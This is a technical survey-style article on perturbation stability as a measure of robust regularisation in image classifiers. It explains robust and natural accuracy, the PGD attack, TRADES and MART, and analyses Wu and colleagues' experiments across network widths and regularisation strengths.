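# Perturbation stability as a measure of robust regularisation in classifiers

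## What perturbation stability measures

The perturbation stability of a classifier is the fraction of inputs whose predicted label, correct or not, stays the same under every small change of a permitted kind. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) named the measure in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, a study of training methods that make neural networks resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. They wanted to separate how often a network's predictions are correct from how stable they are, since the standard score, robust accuracy, combines the two.

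### Small perturbations and how to find them

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Wu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network can do well on the test images and still change its answer when someone alters the pixels very slightly. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows a CIFAR-10 image that a network labels "automobile" beside an altered copy that it labels "truck". Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example.

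"Slightly" needs a definition. The usual one fixes a distance ε and admits every input x' within that distance of x, which gives the perturbation set:

B(x, ε) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε }

Much of the work on images uses the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest change to any pixel. Under that norm, ε limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. Wu and colleagues set ε at 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale of 255, while Bastani and colleagues allowed twenty levels. A stability figure therefore applies only to one norm and one ε. Under a given norm, it can only fall or stay the same as ε grows, because the larger set of allowed perturbations includes the smaller one.

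A perturbation set is too large to check one input at a time. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, count 3 to the power 784 versions of a single handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels when each pixel may change by at most one brightness level. Testers instead search the set for an input that changes the classifier's label, most commonly with the PGD attack (projected gradient descent). PGD starts at or near x and computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's loss, a measure of how bad its prediction is. It takes a short step in that direction, moves the result back into the perturbation set if the step has gone outside, and repeats. Wu and colleagues take 20 steps of 0.007 each, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at about 0.031, so five steps in one direction are enough to go from the centre of the set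 to its edge. A changed label proves that x is unstable, but an attack can miss label changes that a better search would find, so scores based on attacks are upper estimates of stability.

Adversarial training puts the same kind of search inside the training loop. In the general form that Wu and colleagues give, training looks for the network parameters that minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of

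L(x, y) + λ · max [ L(x', y) − L(x, y) ], with the maximum over x' in B(x, ε).

Here L is the loss and y the true label. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input. The second, the robust regularisation term, is the amount by which the worst permitted perturbation raises the loss, and λ is the regularisation strength. At λ = 1 the two copies of L(x, y) cancel and only the worst-case loss remains, which is the best-known version of adversarial training. At λ = 0.5 the objective weights ordinary and worst-case loss equally. TRADES, a later method, replaces the loss difference with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs at x and x'. Wu and colleagues intend perturbation stability to measure, from the network itself, how strongly the regularisation term has affected it.

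### Correct, stable and robust inputs

Three subsets of a test set are enough to define everything that follows.

- An input is correct if f(x) = y. The share of correct inputs is the natural accuracy, A.
- An input is stable if f(x') = f(x) for every x' in B(x, ε). The share of stable inputs is the perturbation stability, S.
- An input is robust if f(x') = y for every x' in B(x, ε). The share of robust inputs is the robust accuracy, R.

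Wu and colleagues point out that an input is robust exactly when it is both correct and stable. Suppose x is robust, meaning that f(x') = y for every x' in B(x, ε). This set contains x, so f(x) = y and x is correct. Every x' in the set then has the same label as x, so x is stable. Conversely, if x is correct and stable, then f(x') = f(x) = y for every x' in the set, so x is robust.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs. It gets 80 right, and 50 of those are stable. It gets the other 20 wrong, and 12 of those are stable.

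| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

So A = 80%, R = 50% and S = 62%. The 30 inputs that are correct but unstable make up the boundary error, which always equals A − R. The 12 inputs that keep the same wrong label are stable errors, and robust accuracy does not distinguish them from the 8 that are wrong and unstable. Ranzato and Zanella call the four cells robustness (50), fragility (30), vulnerability (12) and breakage (8). This fourfold division is the right one, although "vulnerability" is a slightly odd name for inputs whose label no permitted attack changes.

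Since the four cells add up to the whole, stability is what remains after taking away the two unstable ones:

S = 1 − (A − R) − (share wrong and unstable)

In the example this is 100 − 30 − 8 = 62. One can equally build S up from the left-hand column, as R plus the share of stable errors. That share cannot be less than zero or more than the whole natural error, 1 − A, and so

R ≤ S ≤ R + (1 − A).

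A reader who knows only that the classifier in the example has A = 80% and R = 50% can narrow S only to between 50% and 70%. The width of this interval always equals the natural error, so the two published accuracies determine stability less precisely when the classifier is less accurate.

How much this matters in practice depends on where real classifiers fall within the interval, and they can fall at either end. The table below compares two examples. The first is a narrow network that Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES at λ = 6. The second is one of Ranzato and Zanella's random forests, which classifies handwritten digits by combining the scores of five shallow decision trees. The last two columns give conditional stability, which is the share of stable inputs among those classified correctly and among those misclassified.

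| | A | R | Bounds on S | S | Stable among correct | Stable among wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (Wu and colleagues) | 76.3% | 47.8% | 47.8–71.6% | 69.3% | 63% | 91% |
| Forest (Ranzato and Zanella) | 76.1% | 18.0% | 18.0–41.9% | 20.2% | 24% | 9% |

Natural accuracy and the width of the interval are almost the same in the two rows, but S lies near the top of the interval for the network and near the bottom for the forest, because most of the network's mistakes are firm and most of the forest's are not. The rows don't show which model is better, since the images differ, the network faced perturbations eight times as large, only the network had adversarial training, and the forest's figures come from an exact check while the network's come from PGD.

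The network is typical of its family. Wu and colleagues report A, R and S for 33 combinations of training method, width and λ, and in every one S falls between 1.7 and 5.2 percentage points below its upper bound. Among the TRADES networks, roughly 87% to 93% of misclassified inputs kept their predicted label under attack. With ordinary adversarial training, the share was about 80% for most networks and 68% at the lowest. Some of this stability may come from the attack itself. If PGD maximises the loss for the true label, it can raise the loss on a misclassified input without changing the predicted label, and so may miss perturbations that would change it.

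R and S are nearly equal when a classifier is very accurate. Ranzato and Zanella's forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 25 has A = 96.2%, R = 39.3% and S = 39.4%, so reporting S as well as R adds almost nothing.

### A score that needs no true labels

The definition of a stable input does not use the label y. Measuring S requires a classifier, inputs and a way of searching the perturbation set, with the classifier's own prediction f(x) as the reference. A tester can therefore measure stability on unlabelled images, which is impossible for A and R.

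The drawback is that S cannot distinguish a good classifier from a useless one. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 100%. With ten equally common classes, it would have A = R = 10%, and S would equal its upper bound of 10% + 90%. Wu and colleagues mention this case, using the example of an untrained network that gives every image the same label. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) considers requiring a classifier to keep its label within some fixed distance of every possible input, but rejects the idea because only a constant classifier could comply. Wherever two labels meet, some points lie right beside the border. All these definitions therefore consider only inputs drawn from the data.

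A classifier that is not constant can also be highly stable without being accurate. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculate stability exactly for classifiers that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" only if certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose a classifier requires ten such bits, and the perturbation flips a single bit. The answer can change only if all ten bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0, which happens for 11 strings in every 1,024, so S is 98.9%. If the correct answer is determined by an eleventh bit that the classifier ignores, the classifier is right only half the time, but its stability is still 98.9% because the formula for S does not include the correct answer.

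### Earlier names for the same quantity

Several metrics for the share of stable inputs already existed under other names when Wu and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. The oldest described here predates their paper by four years.

Bastani and colleagues defined the "pointwise robustness" of a classifier at x as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label. The "adversarial frequency" is the share of inputs for which that distance is at most ε. Apart from inputs at a distance of exactly ε, this equals 1 − S, and it does not use true labels. They also defined "adversarial severity", the average distance to the nearest label change among the inputs counted as unstable, because the frequency does not distinguish labels that change very close to x from those that change only near distance ε.

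Bastani and colleagues defined adversarial frequency without true labels, but remarked that it corresponds to the accuracy on adversarial examples used in earlier work. One minus adversarial frequency equals that accuracy only if the classifier gets every original input right. The confusion persisted in later work. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes robustness as accuracy on worst-case inputs and formalises it as adversarial frequency. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists adversarial frequency as a measure of global robustness.

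Theorists distinguished the two quantities more carefully. The July 2018 text of Wang and colleagues' paper uses both, calling S "robustness with respect to a distribution" and R "astuteness". That autumn, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defined "prediction-change risk" and noted explicitly that the original prediction may be wrong. Diochnos and colleagues then sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x') with. Comparing it with f(x) gives a risk of 1 − S, and comparing it with the true label of x gives a risk of 1 − R. The two risks are equal when every original prediction is correct.

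Diochnos and colleagues preferred a third comparison, with the true label of x' itself, because a perturbation might change the correct label. A perfect classifier would then change its answer too, and both S and R would penalise it for this. The objection is sound, but the comparison is hard to use because labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes this problem and uses the true label of x instead.

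The term "stability" comes from work on decision trees. In April 2019, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) called a classifier robust on an input if it assigned the same class under every permitted perturbation, whether or not that class was correct. Ranzato and Zanella's tree paper, published on 3 April 2020, some months before Wu and colleagues' paper, renamed this property stability and kept "robustness" for inputs that are also classified correctly. It defined stability as a ratio over a test set, which is the same quantity as perturbation stability. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) calls stability and robustness "classic definitions", and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms again. Both papers justify the need for robustness with the example of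 a constant classifier, which is stable on every input.

The measure therefore predates Wu and colleagues, whose review of related work mentions none of these papers. Their contribution was to tie the stable fraction to one term of the training objective and track it as they changed that term's weight, whereas the earlier papers used it to describe or certify a finished classifier. Wu and colleagues' name for the measure, "perturbation stability", is still used in the literature on neural networks, though at least one later theoretical paper uses the term for a different quantity, for which smaller values are better.

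## How the training objective acts on stability

Perturbation stability (S) is based on a count of label changes. A tiny adjustment to a network's parameters usually leaves this count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and cannot guide training. Training methods therefore minimise a smooth penalty, which raises S only to the extent that lowering the penalty also reduces the number of label changes. It often does, but the mathematical guarantee is weaker than one might expect for a measure that Wu and colleagues proposed for the strength of regularisation.

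### One objective and its special cases

In the general objective of Wu and colleagues, the loss on the unperturbed input, L(x, y), does not depend on x'. One can take it out of the maximum and collect terms:

(1 − λ) · L(x, y) + λ · max L(x', y), with the maximum over x' in B(x, ε).

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the worst-case objective, λ = 1, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approximating the maximum with PGD. Equal weighting, λ = 0.5, corresponds to the older method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. This match is loose because they replaced the maximum with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits, their training cut a network's error on such one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a network that resists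 one-step attacks can still fail against a longer search.

Wu and colleagues also used values of λ above 1, where the weight on L(x, y) is negative. At λ = 2, the objective is twice the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss. A network can then lower the objective by assigning less probability to the correct class on the unperturbed image while the worst-case loss stays the same. This narrows the gap between the two losses by raising the ordinary loss.

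The loss difference also depends on the true label, whereas S does not. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 40%, and permitted perturbations can raise this to as much as 60% but cannot lower it. The predicted label can change, so the input is unstable. But no perturbation raises the loss, so the penalty is zero.

### TRADES step by step

TRADES removes the true label from the penalty. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and D measures the difference between two such lists, then Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimise the average of

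L(p(x), y) + λ · max D(p(x), p(x')).

Zhang and colleagues write the strength as 1/λ, so a small λ in their paper corresponds to a large λ here. For D, most later work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes k of p_k(x) · ln[p_k(x) / p_k(x')], which is zero when the two outputs agree. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on p(x). *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, still includes TRADES among its methods, with the KL divergence and λ = 6.

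On CIFAR-10, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of 128 training images.
2. Copy each image and add very faint random noise. Without the noise the search could not start, because D is at its minimum when x' = x and its gradient there is zero.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 0.007 on the copy, with ε at 0.031, following the gradient of D instead of the gradient of the loss.
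4. Hold the copies fixed, average L(p(x), y) + λD over the batch, and take one gradient step in the network's parameters to reduce it.
5. Go on to the next batch, for 100 passes through the training set.

TRADES uses the true label only in the first term of step 4. The search for x' and the penalty don't use it, so unlabelled images can help to estimate the penalty, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This makes TRADES more similar to S than the loss difference is. It also shares a weakness of S, since a network that gives the same output for every image has zero KL penalty.

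On a misclassified image, the TRADES penalty discourages any change in output, even towards the right answer, whereas the loss difference discourages only changes away from it. This may partly explain why misclassified images in Wu and colleagues' experiments kept their labels more often under TRADES than under ordinary adversarial training.

### What the TRADES theorems prove

The robust error, 1 − R, is the natural error plus the boundary error, (1 − A) + (A − R). Zhang and colleagues' first theorem bounds both parts for two classes. The classifier computes a score s(x), and the sign of the score is the label, so s(x) · s(x') is negative when the labels at x and x' differ. They then take a smooth or piecewise smooth loss φ that is at least 1 for negative arguments. The hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), is one. Their proof contains this chain:

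A − R ≤ 1 − S ≤ average over x of max φ(λ · s(x) · s(x')).

The first inequality drops the requirement that the input be classified correctly. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, this adds the 8 wrong and unstable inputs to the 30 correct and unstable ones. The second inequality replaces a yes-or-no event with a quantity that is never smaller. Perturbation stability therefore appeared in the middle of the TRADES proof a year before Wu and colleagues named it.

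The full theorem bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. This excess is at most the penalty above plus a second term, which comes from the excess ordinary loss and, with the hinge loss, equals it. Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s and described the difference between the two sides as very small. The difference was small in absolute terms, at 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

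Their second theorem is that the bound is tight. For any excess error between 0 and 1, some data distribution, scoring function and strength make the two sides of the bound as close as one likes. The classifier in the proof gives every input the negative label, so S is 100%, the boundary error is zero, and all the excess error is natural error. The theorem therefore rules out a better bound of this form that holds for all distributions, but it does not show how closely the penalty follows 1 − S when labels do change.

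The algorithm also departs from the theorem by multiplying the whole penalty by λ, which the theorem places inside φ. The KL divergence can be far below 1 when a label changes, so it does not satisfy the second inequality in the chain. Yang, Kong and Kim acknowledge this gap for their own variant of TRADES in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*.

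### A toy example with strips

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε, so ε = 0.1 gives ten strips. Every point is within ε of a strip with the opposite label. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, follows the strips exactly and has a natural error of 0 and a robust error of 1. The "all-one" classifier, which labels every point positive, has a natural error and a robust error of 1/2 each.

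One can fill in the steps between them by starting from the all-one classifier and correcting the negative strips one at a time, from left to right.

| Negative strips labelled correctly | A | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all-one) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 (Bayes-optimal) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each corrected strip raises natural accuracy by 10 points, lowers stability by 20 points and adds 20 points of boundary error. If training could minimise the natural error plus λ times the boundary error over these classifiers, it would select the Bayes-optimal classifier for every λ below 0.5 and the all-one classifier for every λ above 0.5. S would therefore jump from 0 to 100% at λ = 0.5, skipping the intermediate rows. Both R and S are highest here for the all-one classifier, which ignores its input.

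### What a larger λ guarantees

A short argument shows that a stronger weight on the penalty cannot make the penalty larger, provided that training finds exact minimisers. Write N for the average ordinary loss and P for the average penalty. Let θ₁ be parameters that minimise N + λ₁P, and θ₂ parameters that minimise N + λ₂P, with λ₂ greater than λ₁. Each does at least as well as the other at its own λ, so

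N(θ₁) + λ₁P(θ₁) ≤ N(θ₂) + λ₁P(θ₂)

N(θ₂) + λ₂P(θ₂) ≤ N(θ₁) + λ₂P(θ₁).

Adding the two lines cancels every N and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) · [P(θ₂) − P(θ₁)] ≤ 0.

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, P(θ₂) cannot exceed P(θ₁). The first line then gives N(θ₁) ≤ N(θ₂), so the ordinary loss cannot fall as λ increases. This argument holds for any model and any penalty that does not itself depend on λ. If P were exactly 1 − S on the training images, a larger λ would never lower S on those images.

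In practice P is different, and training does not find exact minimisers. It follows gradients through a landscape with many local minima and stops after a fixed number of passes. The inner search is also inexact. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, but not proof, that PGD gets close to the maximum. Wu and colleagues sometimes saw a negative loss difference early in training. The true maximum cannot be negative, because the perturbation set includes x itself, where the difference is zero, so they replaced negative values with zero.

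The proof also concerns the training images, whereas testers measure S on new ones, and stability can differ between the two. Late in TRADES training, robust accuracy on test images can decline, and Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling stability rather than to natural accuracy.

Even exact training on unlimited data would leave the difference between a continuous penalty and a yes-or-no event. Take two classes, and suppose that a network gives the first class a probability of 0.52 at x and 0.48 at the worst x'. The label changes, and the KL divergence is

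0.52 · ln(0.52/0.48) + 0.48 · ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ 0.003 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now suppose that the probability moves from 0.99 to 0.60. The label stays the same, and the divergence is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.40) ≈ 0.46 nats.

The stable input incurs more than 140 times the penalty of the unstable one.

This is enough for a larger λ to reduce S. Suppose the first class is correct, and training can produce either a network that behaves in the first way on every image or one that always behaves in the second way. Their ordinary losses are 0.65 and 0.01, respectively.

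| | S | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 falls to 0.48 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 falls to 0.60 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 2.76 |

Raising λ from 1 to 6 changes which network has the lower total, from the stable one to the unstable one. The penalty falls, as the proof requires, but S drops from 100% to 0%. Real training can reach many more networks, including better ones than these two, and S did rise with λ in Wu and colleagues' experiments. This example shows only that the rise is an empirical finding and does not follow from the objective.

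A low penalty limits how many confident predictions can be unstable. With two classes, the label can change only if the leading probability p falls to one half, and the KL divergence is then at least ln 2 + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p). This threshold is 0.37 nats for p = 0.9 but less than 0.001 for p = 0.52. If every image had a leading probability of at least 0.9 and the average worst-case divergence were 0.03, at most about 8% of the images could be unstable. The same average would put almost no limit on the unstable share if the leading probabilities were close to one half.

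The worst-case loss at λ = 1 has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) recounts an example in which the inputs of both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A scoring function equals 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it equals −1/n. As n grows, both scores approach 0 and the average worst-case loss approaches its minimum for any convex loss. Yet a permitted perturbation can move any input to the centre and flip its predicted label, so S is 0 and the robust error is 1, twice that of a constant classifier. Frank regards such cases as atypical. When the data have a probability density, they arise only if the problem has several optimal robust classifiers that differ non-trivially.

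### The Lipschitz bound and the scale of the scores

Wu and colleagues connect stability to the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function changes within the perturbation set around an input. Call this constant K for the loss. The straight line from x to x' stays inside B(x, ε), so along it the loss can rise by at most K times the distance travelled. That distance is at most ε, and therefore

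max [ L(x', y) − L(x, y) ] ≤ εK.

Under the maximum norm, K is the largest sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the pixels, at any point in the set. With ε = 8/255 and K = 10, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by more than about 0.31.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the constant can serve as a surrogate for perturbation stability. This conclusion is too strong, because the bound limits the penalty and does not involve labels. A guarantee about labels also requires the margin m(x), the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If M is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between those scores (or, with more than two classes, the largest such constant over the rival classes), then the label cannot change when m(x) is greater than εM.

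Multiplying all scores by 0.1 makes both M and the margin ten times smaller. The highest score remains the highest at every point, so no label changes and S stays the same. The constant of the loss also changes, but not by exactly a factor of ten, because the loss is not proportional to the scores.

Rescaling the scores also changes the TRADES penalty. In the example where the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, dividing the scores by ten changes these probabilities to 0.61 and 0.51. The KL divergence drops from 0.46 to 0.02, while the ordinary loss rises from 0.01 to 0.49. At λ = 6, the total objective falls from 2.76 to 0.62. A strong penalty can therefore greatly change a network's confidence without changing S.

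### Penalties that vary from input to input

In all these objectives, λ is the same for every input. Other methods multiply the penalty by a weight that depends on how the network currently treats the input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou et al., 2020) introduced MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), one of the best known of these methods.

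An experiment on CIFAR-10 started with an ordinary adversarially trained network that classified 87% of the training images correctly. The network was then retrained with different treatment for either the 13% it got wrong or an equally large set it got right. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect. Adding a KL penalty helped for both sets, but more for the misclassified images.

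MART starts from the robust error and adds the misclassified inputs whose label changes under perturbation. In the example of 100 inputs, this gives 50 + 8 = 58. Adding the natural error to the unstable share gives the same total, 20 + 38. The two sums always agree because each counts inputs that are both misclassified and unstable twice, and the other failures once. In terms of counts, MART's target is therefore to minimise (1 − A) + (1 − S). TRADES has the same target at λ = 1 if 1 − S replaces the boundary error, as it does in the TRADES proof. However, the two sums are equal only if the search finds every kind of label change. MART's search raises the loss for the true label, so it tends to miss changes from a wrong label to the right one.

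For training, MART replaces the counts with smooth terms. The first is a loss on the perturbed input, and the second is

λ · KL(p(x), p(x')) · (1 − p_y(x)),

where p_y(x) is the probability of the true class at the unperturbed input. With λ = 5, an image on which the network gives the true class 0.95 has an effective strength of 0.25, and an image with 0.10 has one of 4.5. No single number describes how strongly such a penalty acts.

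Yang and colleagues instead use the probability at the perturbed input, with a weight proportional to 1 − p_y(x'). If an image's true class has a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.3 after it, MART gives the image a weight of 0.1 because the network classifies the original well, while Yang and colleagues give it 0.7 because the attack succeeds. They keep the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input, as TRADES does, and derive their weight from a bound that counts a label change only if the true class ends up with a probability below one half. With two classes, this counts exactly the boundary error, which excludes changes from the wrong label to the right one even though they lower S.

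Yang and colleagues derive another bound that suggests weighting by p_y(x), the reverse of MART's choice, and report that the resulting method beats MART by a large margin. MART also differs from their methods in its first term, so the weight may not account for the whole difference. Which inputs need the most regularisation remains an open theoretical question.

Their comparison with TRADES shows which images an input-dependent weight affects. They grouped test images by the probability that a separate adversarially trained network gave to the true class under attack, then counted the images in each group that each method classified robustly.

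| Probability of true class under attack | Robust under TRADES | Robust under Yang and colleagues' method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 63 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 5 |

Of the 166 additional robust images, 161 lie outside the easiest group. These counts measure robustness, not S, but S would hide the same pattern because it also counts every image equally. If a new weight made 40 difficult images stable and 40 easy ones unstable, S would not change. Conditional stability would change only if the two sets of 40 contained different numbers of correctly classified images.

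In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to improve machine-learning methods, an agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a TRADES variant with λ = 6 and the weight 1 − p_y(x'), which is the weight Yang and colleagues use, up to a constant. *Robust Alignment* (2026) instead varies the perturbation size, training with smaller perturbations on images near the decision boundary. S at one fixed ε then combines images that were trained with different perturbation sizes, so a tester would have to measure S at several values of ε to tell a weaker penalty from a smaller training perturbation.

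## Experiments that vary regularisation strength and network width

The objective does not guarantee that a larger λ raises perturbation stability (S), so evidence that S measures regularisation must come from training runs. Zhang and colleagues varied λ on one small network and published only natural accuracy (A) and robust accuracy (R). Wu and colleagues then varied λ and network width together and measured A, R and S. Their results support the claim that stronger regularisation makes predictions more stable, but give much weaker support to the claim that wider networks are less stable.

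### The TRADES sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of λ from 0.1 to 5. They attacked each network with 20 PGD steps of size 0.003 at ε = 0.031. From the lowest λ to the highest, R rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and A fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. S must lie between R and R + (1 − A). The last column is R divided by A, the share of correctly classified images that are stable.

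| λ | A | R | Range of S | R/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 26.5–35.2% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 37.7–48.2% | 42% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 44.7–57.7% | 51% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 48.2–63.0% | 57% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 50.6–68.9% | 62% |

S is at most 35.2% at λ = 0.1 and at least 50.6% at λ = 5, so it rose by between 15 and 42 points, regardless of how many misclassified images were stable. The ranges for λ = 1 and λ = 5 overlap, so the accuracies alone do not prove that S rose between them. However, S could have fallen only if nearly all misclassified images were stable at λ = 1 and few were stable at λ = 5, which would be odd.

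On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same calculation gives a narrow range for S because the networks make so few mistakes. With ε = 0.1, S lies between 91.1% and 91.7% at λ = 0.1 and between 95.7% and 96.5% at λ = 5. Natural accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues used λ = 1 and λ = 6 in their main experiments. The larger value lies just outside the sweep, and R on CIFAR-10 was still rising slightly when the sweep ended. They also moved from ResNet-18 to a much wider network without repeating the sweep. Wu and colleagues object to the lack of a new sweep, and their experiments test whether the best λ depends on width.

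### The grid of widths and strengths

Wu and colleagues used TRADES to train WideResNet-34, a 34-layer network whose width factor multiplies the number of channels in its layers. They ran each combination of three widths (1, 5 and 10) and six values of λ three times. They kept Zhang and colleagues' batch size and number of passes, but halved the learning rate (which scales each gradient step) on every pass after the 75th. They tested with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives average A / R / S in per cent, with the highest R for each width in bold.

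| λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 47.81 / 69.33 | 84.44 / 54.45 / 68.27 | 84.90 / 54.18 / 67.25 |
| 9 | 73.78 / **48.01** / 71.92 | 82.77 / 55.34 / 70.66 | 84.13 / 55.29 / 69.08 |
| 12 | 72.29 / 47.87 / 73.33 | 81.59 / **55.61** / 72.00 | 83.59 / 55.98 / 70.18 |
| 15 | 70.98 / 47.15 / 73.79 | 80.69 / 55.49 / 72.87 | 82.81 / 55.96 / 70.87 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 47.02 / 74.63 | 79.97 / 55.43 / 73.77 | 82.21 / **56.43** / 72.04 |
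| 21 | 68.95 / 46.26 / 75.17 | 79.25 / 55.31 / 74.15 | 81.74 / 56.07 / 72.11 |

At every width, each increase in λ lowers A and raises S. At width 10, increasing λ from 6 to 18 lowers A from 84.90% to 82.21%, and raises S from 67.25% to 72.04% and R from 54.18% to 56.43%. R rises less than half as much as S because stable errors also increase, from 13.1% to 15.6% of all images.

Beyond a certain λ, all the extra stability comes from stable errors. At width 10, S is marginally higher at λ = 21 than at λ = 18 while R is lower, although the difference in S is smaller than the spread between runs. The effect is clearer at width 1. From λ = 9 to λ = 21, S rises by 3.25 points even though R falls by 1.75, because stable errors grow from 23.9% to 28.9% of all images. Choosing λ to maximise S would mean using 21 at every width, which does not give the best R at any of them.

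Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that stability gives a clear hint about the best λ. They state no rule, but one might be to raise λ until S reaches about 72%, since S is 71.92%, 72.00% and 72.04% at the best λ for each width. Their second set of runs counts against this rule. These runs used the loss difference as the penalty, with λ from 1 (ordinary adversarial training) to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best R came at λ = 1.25, 1.75 and 2 for widths 1, 5 and 10, where S was 70.3%, 67.3% and 65.7%. A target for S would have to come from earlier runs with the same training method, and perhaps at the same width.

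The exact position of the best λ is also uncertain. R varies by less than 0.2 points between λ = 12 and λ = 18 at width 5, and between λ = 6 and λ = 12 at width 1. Wider networks do seem to benefit from a larger λ, and the evidence for this is stronger. Raising λ from 6 to 21 lowers R by 1.55 points in the narrowest network and raises it by 1.89 points in the widest. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased R from 30.48% to 32.98% at width 10 but lowered it slightly at width 1. However, the gain at width 10 on CIFAR-10 shrinks to between 0.4 and 1.4 points under three other attacks.

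Wu and colleagues also conclude that the real trade-off is between A and S, and that R is only a consequence of it. This fits the TRADES rows, where A and S always move in opposite directions while R can go either way, but it doesn't fit all of their runs. A network can evidently gain a good deal of stability without losing accuracy, since with the loss difference at width 10, raising λ from 1 to 1.75 increased S by 4.05 points and R by 3.53, while A changed by at most 0.1 points.

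### Does width lower stability?

At λ = 6, S falls from 69.33% at width 1 to 68.27% at width 5 and 67.25% at width 10. S also falls with width at every other λ in both sets of runs, and Wu and colleagues conclude that greater width always hurts perturbation stability and makes networks more vulnerable. However, S averages over correctly classified and misclassified images, which behave very differently. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

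| Penalty | Width | A | S | Stable among correct (R/A) | Stable among wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 62.7% | 90.6% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 64.5% | 88.8% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 63.8% | 86.6% |
| Loss difference, λ = 1 | 1 | 77.30% | 66.48% | 62.1% | 81.5% |
| Loss difference, λ = 1 | 5 | 85.82% | 62.23% | 59.3% | 80.1% |
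| Loss difference, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.62% | 61.62% | 58.5% | 80.0% |

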